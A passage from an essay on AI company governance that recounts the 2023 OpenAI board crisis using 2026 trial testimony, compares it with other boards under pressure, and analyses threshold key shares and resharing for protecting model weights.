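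Toner disputed this in a public post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, denying that she had brought about the call or that the other directors had supported a merger. Sutskever was vague on several points and Toner's denial was not under oath, so it is hard to know how seriously the directors took the proposal. But neither disputes that the call happened, so within about two days of firing the chief executive, four directors were at least listening to a plan to put OpenAI under a competitor's management.

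Meanwhile, Murati, the interim chief executive, moved to rehire Altman and Brockman, as Fortune (2023) reported, and D'Angelo knew about it. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", and that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her staff how much her own complaints had contributed to the firing.

D'Angelo was looking for an arrangement his fellow directors would accept. Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected one version and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". On Sunday the board announced that it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

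Around 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask which way things were going, and she told him they were going very badly. He offered to walk away if that would help and asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. In the same 78-message exchange, he asked whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees. Murati thought it wouldn't matter, because she believed the directors didn't care if everyone quit and only wanted to keep Altman away from artificial general intelligence. She was writing to an ally in the middle of the night, so her account may be unfair to the directors.

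### The job offer and the staff letter

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research lab. Nadella later testified that he wanted to stop them from founding their own company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, and that he feared OpenAI's employees would leave en masse. He also had to reassure customers who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

The same day, OpenAI's employees sent the board their letter, threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned themselves. They also wanted two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, who had left the board that summer. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

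Counts of the signatures differ, mainly because people kept signing. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700 employees, which matches early reports. Field gives more than 750, which includes signatures from the following days and is probably closest to the final total. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so roughly 97 percent signed. Some may have signed because their colleagues had, but even far fewer resignations would have crippled the company.

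Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever signed it too. Early that morning he had posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He testified that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the firing.

Money is another possible explanation. Heath reports that Sutskever had about $4 billion of vested shares in OpenAI at the time, though Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his stake. Either way, the two people who had supplied the written case against Altman were now asking the directors who had acted on it to resign.

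Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to having the board resign. Scott replied, "For real this time?", which suggests he had heard this before. The directors also faced pressure from Shear, the new interim chief executive. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a profile of the people involved, he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

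### Choosing the new directors

By Tuesday 21 November, Altman was discussing possible directors in a group text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Most of the names were secret until May 2026, when Nadella testified and a fuller version of the exchange became public. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* lists them. Scott answered "strong, strong no" to the suggestion of Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Bing Gordon, a venture investor, was dropped when Nadella noted his ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024.

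That evening Altman proposed a board of three: Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Smith thought Summers was "so mercurial" that appointing him would be too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given the situation. "it's bullshit but i want to save this", he wrote, and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

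At 10:03 that night, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle on those terms. It was already Wednesday, 22 November, in most of the country, so some accounts give that date for the deal.

Musk's lawyers argued that the texts showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no vote. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board was legally free to do so, and Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted, since Summers joined despite Smith's doubts. But Microsoft was also offering jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, so its opinions would have been hard to ignore. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a mature board that would keep OpenAI from falling apart.

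Altman influenced the choice of new directors more than Microsoft did. He had already recommended Taylor for the board earlier in the year. McCauley testified that she doubted whether Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. She recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor himself had brought up his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him for a seat. She knew less about Summers. The outside directors had set out that year to recruit safety specialists, but the board formed under the deal had none.

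### Seats before, during and after

The agreement took effect on 29 November, when Altman formally returned. In messages OpenAI published that day, he told employees that the company had not lost any of them and that Pachocki and two other researchers had rejoined. The table shows who held a board seat at each stage.

| Director | Start of 2023 | Before the vote | After the vote | From 29 November | How the seat changed |
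|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | Yes | No | No | No | Resigned, March 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Yes | No | No | No | Resigned, early 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Yes | No | No | No | Resigned, mid-2023 |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | No | No | Removed by four directors, 17 November; rejoined in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Yes | Yes | No | No | Removed by the same four, 17 November |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Negotiated exit, agreed 21 November |
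| Helen Toner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Negotiated exit, agreed 21 November |
| Tasha McCauley | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Negotiated exit, agreed 21 November |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept the seat under the deal |
| Bret Taylor | No | No | No | Yes | Joined as chair under the deal |
| Larry Summers | No | No | No | Yes | Joined under the deal; resigned in November 2025 |
| **Total** | **9** | **6** | **4** | **3** | |

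Microsoft also gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. It gave up that seat in July 2024, when competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

### Two accounts of the firing

Toner told the jury by video that Altman's firing had no single cause. Newsday (2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley confirmed six examples in her deposition. Altman had been slow to add a safety specialist to the board and had not told directors about ChatGPT before its release. Three more examples involved the safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review new models: Altman had said that it had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without its review, and had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a newer version, GPT-4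 Turbo, didn't need a review. He had also falsely said that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave OpenAI's board.

Toner added that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman had also proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

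Altman told the court on 12 May 2026 that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, ABC7 News reported. He said he was unaware of some of the accusations, criticised the way the directors had removed him, and called the episode "an incredible betrayal". Under cross-examination he agreed that people he had done business with had called him a liar, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), but he maintained that he was trustworthy.

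The accusations are not equally strong. McCauley is a direct witness to what she had or hadn't said about Toner. The GPT-4 Turbo accusation is based on screenshots from Murati. Sutskever put it in his memo without speaking to the company lawyer concerned, and at the time of his deposition he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety review. On the Startup Fund, Fan and Nguyen cite reporting that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest and that the arrangement was meant to be temporary. That counters the suspicion that he was profiting, but not the complaint that the board should have known about the arrangement.

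Murati's testimony supports parts of both accounts. She said that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth, but she also described her concerns as entirely about management. Sutskever, who estimated his current stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, had a strong financial reason to play down the memo, but he confirmed that he had written and believed it. Altman may well not have meant to deceive anyone, but a board doesn't have to prove intent before it dismisses a chief executive whose information it no longer trusts.

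Fan and Nguyen are less sympathetic to the directors. They point out that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes long-term risks from AI seriously. They suggest that ideology may have influenced the board's decisions. The sworn evidence doesn't rule this out, but all six of McCauley's examples concern Altman's honesty or his dealings with the board, and a director with any ideology could have objected to them.

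### The law firm's review and the verdict

The deal included an independent review of the firing. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, and that their public statement of 17 November accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had acted without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

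That last finding doesn't contradict the directors, though it sounds like a rebuke. Hardly any conduct obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive, and the directors only had to show that the choice was theirs to make. Taylor told reporters the review had also concluded that the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

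The review also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This seems hard to reconcile with McCauley's list, half of which concerned safety reviews. Most likely, the directors were complaining that Altman had not been honest, not claiming that a particular model was dangerous. But a board that relies on its chief executive to say which models have passed review can hardly separate his honesty from the models' safety.

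OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check the summary against the evidence. Altman had proposed both members of the committee as directors, and they joined the board under the deal that brought him back. They would have found it awkward to conclude that he should not have returned. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he felt too removed from the process to judge the investigation. The criticism of the directors' haste is still credible, because Sutskever made much the same criticism under oath.

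On the day OpenAI published the summary, it announced that Altman would rejoin the board and that three new directors would join. His exclusion from the board, one of the deal's main concessions to the departing directors, had lasted just over three months.

The trial didn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman either, because the jury was never asked. Musk's complaint was about OpenAI's conversion into a business, and the jury didn't reach the merits of that. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year limit for suing. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

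### Legal power and the pressure to give it up

The directors kept their legal power throughout, and the new directors took office because the old ones agreed to it. No court suspended the old board's decision, and no investor or employee had a vote. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors held a majority of the four seats. They could presumably have filled the empty seats with safety specialists that Monday and carried on.

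If the directors had held out, they would have been left in charge of very little. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft was prepared to compensate them for their OpenAI shares, so they might have been able to follow Altman without losing that money. In texts that Heath quotes, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that this would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares included. Spread over about 770 people, even the lower figure comes to more than $30 million each, though the real amounts would have been very uneven.

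Microsoft could also have continued without OpenAI. Under the 2023 version of their agreement, it had rights to all the intellectual property OpenAI developed except artificial general intelligence, and could place up to 20 employees inside the company. Nadella said in court that the technology would not have disappeared if OpenAI had imploded. So the directors could not even be sure that refusing would keep OpenAI's existing technology out of Altman's hands. He would probably have kept working with it at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to put OpenAI's mission first.

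The three outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, so threats to their own finances can't explain why they gave in. The employees' threat to leave endangered the mission the directors were there to protect, since a nonprofit with no researchers could do little to make artificial general intelligence safe. Toner had apparently been willing to say that the company's destruction could serve the mission, and only a board that held this view could have tested whether the employees would really leave. But the directors would have had to act on it after only three or four days, with a chief executive who was threatening to resign and without having told the public what Altman had done.

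The directors bargained and got some of what they wanted: D'Angelo kept his seat, there would be a review, and Altman and Brockman were left off the board. Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. His denial may be true, since Microsoft's job offer made a demand unnecessary.

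## Do other boards hold out under pressure?

OpenAI's directors gave way to their staff and their largest investor. Other boards have faced pressure from an owner, a buyer and a president. None of their directors held a key, but all had to make decisions that mattered to powerful people.

### An owner bound by contract

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for political activism, sold itself to the consumer goods company Unilever in 2000, for $326 million according to Just Food. To preserve the activism, the merger agreement created a board on which most directors were independent of Unilever and chose their own successors. According to the company's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), the agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for protecting the brand. Terms quoted by Free Ben & Jerry's (2026), a campaign against the company's present owner, let the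 board stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark and barred Unilever from removing an independent director unless most of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Food Online (2000) reported at the time of the sale that two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement.

For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private, according to Fried and Reiter. Then in July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor because it sold ice cream in the occupied West Bank. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in response. In 2022 Unilever gave the distributor the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. On 1 July the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against,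 but Unilever replied that "the deal has already closed" (Fortune, 2022). The two sides settled later that year.

The directors had only an approval right over the trademark, so Unilever could complete the sale first and argue about it afterwards. In this dispute, at least, something like a key share would probably have helped the directors.

It would have helped less with what came next. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. About a week later, Ben & Jerry's announced that directors who had served more than nine years could not stand for re-election, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025). The limit applied retroactively, and three directors lost their seats, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The last independent directors left on 1 January 2026 after they did not certify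 a new code of conduct, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry's board* (2026). Only two of the eight directors remained, and Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) links both to Magnum and Unilever.

The agreement restricted removing directors, but the new rules made them ineligible instead. In a January 2026 court filing, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) cited the removal clause in the directors' defence. Magnum, however, alleges that Mittal was abusive and fostered a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), while Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

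The courts have given the former directors little help so far. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in their lawsuit and part of an eighth. Stempel (2026), in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, reports his ruling that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors, but could challenge the new eligibility rules. Within a week, the company named three new independent directors. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, describes their experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, so they may well share some of their predecessors' views. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, argues that the company appointed them improperly, but a spokesperson told Wells-Spackman (2026), in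 *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the appointments follow the merger agreement.

### A buyer for the whole company

Twitter's directors lost their seats because they sold the company. In April 2022 Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. The board adopted a poison pill, a plan that lets other stockholders buy new shares at a discount if one holder's stake passes a set level, which makes a hostile takeover very expensive. Ten days later it accepted the offer. When Musk tried to back out in July, the company sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, and shortly before the trial he agreed to complete the purchase.

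Twitter's sale to Elon Musk closed on 27 October 2022. All nine directors then left the board, and Musk became the sole director. The merger agreement they had approved already specified who would run the company after the sale, so no vote was needed to remove them.

In one sense this board did hold out, since it made a very rich man keep a promise he regretted, but it was defending a price. An ordinary Delaware board must put price first when it sells control, so its directors would find it hard to turn down a high bid from a buyer who might be careless with model weights. The buyer wouldn't need to ask anyone to export the weights, because it would acquire the company, the encrypted file and the right to choose the directors. Any key shares that pass with the board seats would go to its nominees.

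### A share price and a president

Nvidia makes the chips that most frontier models run on. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026). The board accepted his resignation unanimously, and on 17 November its chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that it did not intend to reinstate him. Six days later the ten directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026).

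The board was under pressure because Nvidia's stock had fallen sharply and technology founders, including Musk, were calling for Huang's return (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On Sunday 22 November, President Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*), and the board announced the reinstatement the next day. It said it was satisfied with Huang's candour and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident he posed no national security risk. Trump claimed credit, and the stock was up about a third at midday.

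Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, told the Associated Press that the board had endangered the company by giving in to Trump. That may be right, but a defensible change of mind would look much the same from outside. The directors owed their duties to stockholders, who plainly wanted Huang back, and the government's assurance addressed the most serious concern about him. They also had few alternatives. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026) reported that Huang had no obvious replacement.

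Nvidia's directors lost no formal power. All ten kept their seats, and Jones remained chair. According to the company's announcement, a committee of independent directors will finish investigating the foreign intelligence effort that reportedly targeted Huang, and another will oversee export controls and national security. The directors' seats may not be entirely safe, though. *輝達丨據報考慮全面改組董事會* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, relays a Semafor report that Nvidia was considering replacing directors and a CNBC report that the board planned no sweeping overhaul.

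The government's part in this is the most worrying for directors with keys. They can't easily check a claim about national security, so if a president asked them to release a model and officials assured them it was safe, they would find it very hard to refuse.

| Board | Who applied the pressure | What changed the outcome | Time taken | What the directors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff and Microsoft | A negotiated exit | Four days | One seat of four |
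| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–22 | Unilever, its owner | Unilever's deal with the distributor | About a year | Their seats, for three more years |
| Twitter, 2022 | Musk, its buyer | A merger the board had approved | Six months from signing to closing | Nothing |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2025–26 | Magnum, its new owner | Term limits and a code of conduct | Under three weeks | A right to challenge the eligibility rules |
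| Nvidia, 2026 | Investors, technology founders and the president | The board's own vote | Six days | Every seat |

### Directors who do too much

People usually worry that directors with a public mission will do too little to pursue it, because they have no financial reason to do so and founders, investors and staff with shares constantly push them towards profit. Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that such directors may also do too much. If investors can't dismiss them and they have no stake in the company's success, little stops them from starting a fight that hurts both the investors and the mission.

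Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank and instead made them permanent. Fried and Reiter write that the dispute cost Unilever billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth, and that Unilever's chief executive resigned. They see the same pattern at OpenAI. Firing Sam Altman nearly wiped out the investors, and several people they describe as safety-oriented, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies.

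The Ben & Jerry's evidence is weaker than it looks. Unilever had other troubles in those years, including a failed £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business that angered its investors. The ice cream was on sale in the West Bank before 2021 and would presumably have stayed there if the directors had said nothing. They lost the chance to stop the sales later, which is a real loss but a smaller one than Fried and Reiter suggest. Nobody can say how safe OpenAI would be if its board had never acted.

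Stockholders elected the boards of both Twitter and Nvidia, so neither case tests whether insulated directors start too many fights. But Nvidia's board reversed itself about as fast as OpenAI's did, so answering to investors doesn't make a board any better at holding out under pressure, though it may make the board less likely to take a stand.

### The pull of staff and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that AI companies have protected their boards against the wrong people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company, planning to raise its profits by polluting more. A small stockholder who dislikes pollution knows her vote won't decide the sale, so she feels little responsibility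 for the result and takes the money. Directors who foresee this pollute first, so that no bidder can offer more. Hart and Zingales's remedies include giving some stockholders extra votes and putting a charitable foundation in charge of the board.

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted remedies of this kind, but they also paid staff and suppliers with stakes in future profits. The chapter calls these people "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any stockholder does, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computers. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which made its employees' shares far more valuable, and Altman told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse its work. The chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI in 2023 as speculative, but the sworn evidence that has since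 emerged about the staff letter and Microsoft's job offers supports it fairly well.

The chapter explains the other boards less well. At Ben & Jerry's the pressure came from the owner, and the chapter treats pressure of that kind as a "virtually nonexistent threat" at AI companies. That is fair for OpenAI, but not for Google DeepMind or xAI, whose parent companies control them much as Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's. Twitter fits Hart and Zingales's original account of a bidder and willing stockholders, and superstakeholders played little part. At Nvidia, founders whose companies depended on its chips and investments behaved like superstakeholders, but ordinary stockholders wanted the same thing. Nvidia also faced pressure from a president, which the chapter's list of pressures does not cover.

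### What the two arguments predict for keyholders

If Fried and Reiter are right, directors with keys would probably either approve everything or refuse something important and lose their seats over it. Key shares might even give investors a stronger reason to remove directors. Unilever could limit the damage by overriding its directors, but a company that can't open its best model keeps losing money until the directors relent or leave.

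Fried and Reiter expect the kill switch on Anthropic's trust to deter its directors from going too far. But it may also make them less effective at pursuing safety, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (Governance Intelligence, 2026), which summarises their paper. This effect would be strongest for a keyholder whose job is to refuse powerful people.

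Directors will rarely refuse a profitable request if the amoral drift argument is right. For example, if management wanted to copy the weights to a large cloud provider, directors who refused would be opposing both employees whose shares would gain from the deal and a supplier whose computers the company needs.

The prediction changes if a chief executive wants sole control of a model. Employees who own stock gain nothing from that and could lose a great deal, so the people who defeated OpenAI's board might side with the directors. If so, directors' key shares would work better against insider capture than against a careless commercial deal. But employees would have to know about the request and distrust the reason for it, and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

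The chapter's remedies would reduce the pressure on directors rather than make them better able to resist it. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents, with an outside body judging the results. The chapter admits that safety is hard to measure, and that some dangers might appear years after employees had received their shares. It also suggests bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps its social commitments. These would raise cash to pay people without giving them a stake in profits, but few investors would want to buy them.

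### A board that held out

Airgas, an American distributor of industrial gases, is a better example of resistance. In February 2010 its rival Air Products made a public offer of $60 a share and later raised it to $70. Airgas' directors thought the company was worth more and kept a poison pill in place. Because the board was staggered, only three seats were up for election at that year's stockholder meeting, and Air Products won all three. The new directors studied the offer and joined the others in rejecting it. In February 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to order the board to drop the pill, and Air Products gave up. Airgas agreed in 2015 to sell itself to Air Liquide for $143 a share.

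A poison pill is the closest thing in corporate law to a key share, since a bidder can't get past it without the board's cooperation or a court order. It let Airgas' directors hold out for a year. They also had advantages that a keyholder might lack. No president wanted the deal, the staff weren't threatening to leave, and the directors were protecting their stockholders' money, as the law expects. A director who kept a model locked to protect the public would be asking stockholders to accept a loss, with no higher bid to prove her right later.

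Page and Katz (2012) argue in *Freezing Out Ben & Jerry* that Ben & Jerry's board had takeover defences it could have tested before it sold the company to Unilever in 2000. Nobody knows whether those defences would have worked.

The amoral drift chapter also mentions companies controlled by foundations, which are common in several European countries. Studies find these companies fairly profitable and suggest that they do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from management and see themselves as the owners. OpenAI has little of that distance because its boards overlap. But these studies mostly measured company performance, not how often the foundations refused something and prevailed.

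### The boards nobody hears about

A board that refuses a chief executive and gets its way seldom makes the news. Suppose 100 boards refuse their chief executives something important. In 90 cases the executive accepts the decision and nobody outside the company hears about it. The other ten become public fights, and the board loses eight of them. Anyone who relied on news reports would conclude that boards lose 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 8 percent.

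These numbers are invented, and the error could also be in the other direction, because boards that expect to lose may never refuse and so wouldn't be among the 100. The cases of OpenAI, Ben & Jerry's, Twitter, Nvidia and Airgas therefore show some of the ways boards lose or win, but not how often. The private disagreements at Ben & Jerry's before 2021 would be better evidence, if anyone published them. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee won are also better evidence, but they became public only because Musk sued.

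## Could rules keep the keys safe when the board changes?

A developer that gives key shares to its directors should assume it may one day lose control of its board, all at once or one seat at a time. It can decide in advance how many shares a captured board would control, what happens to a share when its holder leaves, and how long a new director must wait to receive one.

### Captured shares and missing shares

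Suppose a company issues n key shares, any k of which can open the file, and an executive attempting insider capture gains control of some of the keyholders. With k of them, the executive can open the file, and with n − k + 1, the smallest blocking group, the executive can stop everyone else from opening it.

The company can therefore lose up to k − 1 shares to a captor and still keep the weights safe, and it can do without up to n − k shares and still open the file. Whatever the threshold, the two margins add up to the same number:

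(k − 1) + (n − k) = n − 1

With six shares, the number that can be captured safely and the number that can go missing safely always add up to five. A threshold of four allows for three captured shares or two missing ones, and a threshold of five allows for four captured or one missing. Raising the threshold therefore gives more protection against capture but less against lockout. Issuing more shares raises the total, but it also adds people whom a thief can rob or a blackmailer can threaten.

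Companies that look after digital money rely on the same rule. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) analyzes various attacks on one such system. An attacker who controls fewer keyholders than the threshold can't move the money and learns nothing about the unused secrets, but one who controls enough to meet it can. The keyholders' approval has the same effect whether they agree with a request or were appointed just to approve it.

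### OpenAI's six directors with keys

OpenAI's board dispute in November 2023 makes a good thought experiment, though there is no sign that the directors held key shares. If each of the six had held one share of the key to the company's best unreleased model, and four shares were needed to unlock it, any three directors could have blocked a request.

Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who dismissed Altman, would have held exactly enough shares to open the file. Altman and Brockman would have held two and couldn't have stopped them. What happened next would have depended on whether the shares were seat-bound, passing to whoever next filled the board seat, or person-bound, staying with a named individual after they left the board.

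| Date | Seat-bound shares | Person-bound shares |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November, after the dismissal | The four remaining directors hold four; two belong to empty seats | The four hold four; Altman and Brockman keep two |
| 20 November, after Sutskever changed sides | D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley hold three, and Sutskever one | Three against three, so each side can block and neither can open |
| 29 November, when the new board took office | The new board controls all six | The new board has D'Angelo's share; five people off the board hold the rest |

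With seat-bound shares, any one of the four remaining directors could have blocked the use of the keys that first weekend. If the merger talks with Anthropic had reached the point of sending it a model, Sutskever could have prevented the transfer by withholding his share. On Monday, the three outside directors still had a majority of the board's votes, but they would have been one share short of unlocking any model.

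Somebody would also have had to hold the two shares belonging to the empty seats. The company's security office would be the obvious choice, but its staff would probably have sided with Altman, since nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter against the directors.

On 29 November, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would have received three shares with their seats. As the lawful board, they could then have ordered the security office to release the other three. Seat-bound shares would have protected the weights from the old directors' opponents for the 12 days between the dismissal and the change of board.

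Shares tied to individuals would have stayed with the directors after they left the board. The new board would have had only one of the six shares, too few to open the file or to stop others from opening it. The four people who had dismissed Altman could still have opened it together, although three of them no longer had any authority over the company. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could also have opened it with any one of the others. Former directors are free of most of a director's duties, and nobody can vote them out. Sutskever left in 2024 to start a rival AI company, and he would have taken his share with him.

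Person-bound shares prevent anyone from gaining a key by replacing the board. A company could keep some of that protection by letting a share expire a year after its holder leaves, but making an old share expire is difficult.

### What the keys could not have changed

OpenAI's staff could still have left and trained a successor at Microsoft. The key would have locked up only the models they had already built, and they knew how to build more.

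Microsoft also supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models, so no keyholder could control the models already in service. Researchers are looking for ways to let several parties control a model jointly. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list "shared model governance" among the unsolved problems of model security, and caution that many of the tools they survey are hypothetical.

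Microsoft's legal rights to OpenAI's technology excluded only artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI didn't consider any of its 2023 models to be AGI, so the exclusion wouldn't have helped the directors. But Microsoft could have had a right to a model without having a readable copy. If the directors had withheld an unreleased model that Microsoft was entitled to, Microsoft could have sued, but the file would have stayed locked during the lawsuit, even if Microsoft had the encrypted file on its own servers.

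The keys would have given the directors bargaining power, but only over models not yet in service. They might have used it to win better terms, such as a safety specialist on the new board. The keys would also have given Altman's supporters another reason to want the directors gone quickly.

### Giving a new director a share

When directors change, the company has to issue new shares, ideally without reassembling the key. In the earlier example, the secret 5 was the value at x = 0 of the line 5 + 3x (modulo 11), and the shares were 8, 0 and 3.

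To refresh the shares, the keyholders add a random line that has height 0 at x = 0, say 4x. Its heights at 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 8 and 1, so the new shares are 1, 8 and 4. They lie on the line 5 + 7x, which gives the same secret. In practice, each keyholder contributes one such random line, so nobody knows the sum of the lines.

An old share doesn't work with a new one. Combining the old share from x = 1 with the new share from x = 2, both 8, gives a flat line and the wrong secret, 8. If the keyholders refresh their shares every month, a thief has to steal enough shares within a single month. Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung described this method, proactive resharing, in 1995.

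Handing the key to different people takes one more step. With shares from x = 1 and x = 2, the secret is twice the first share minus the second (2 × 8 − 0 = 16, which leaves 5). Two old keyholders can therefore split their own shares among three new ones, using the random lines 8 + x and 0 + 5x. Each new keyholder receives a piece from both, doubles the first piece and subtracts the second:

| | New holder at x = 1 | New holder at x = 2 | New holder at x = 3 |
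|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of the old share 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Piece of the old share 0 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| New share | 2 | 10 | 7 |

Any two of the new shares again give 5, and nobody has seen that number in the process. To raise the threshold, the old keyholders would use curves instead of lines.

Issuing new shares takes exactly as many old keyholders as opening the file, so any group large enough to open the file can also exclude everyone else. On the evening of the dismissal, the four directors could have issued themselves new shares and left Altman and Brockman with useless ones.

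Resharing changes the shares but not the key, so the old shares 8 and 0 still produce 5 when combined. Old shares become useless only if enough of them are destroyed, and directors can't prove that they have destroyed theirs. If four of OpenAI's six directors had kept their old shares, they could have rebuilt the key years later, however often their successors refreshed the new shares.

After a large change in the board, the company therefore has to change the key. It decrypts the weights with the old key, encrypts them with a new one, splits the new key among the new keyholders, and destroys every copy that the old key can decrypt. Many storage systems encrypt a file with one key and then encrypt that key with a second. Replacing only the second key is not enough, because anyone who kept the old shares and an old backup could still recover the first key and decrypt the file.

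Re-encrypting the model is quick, since a machine working at 2 gigabytes a second can encrypt a two-terabyte file in about 17 minutes. Finding all the old copies is harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that so many teams work on a large model that many people end up with access to its weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it, and having a dedicated team watch how they use it. A company that hadn't done this from the start could hardly be sure it had found every copy. A thief who had already taken an encrypted copy would still have a reason to steal the former directors' key shares for as long as the model was worth having.

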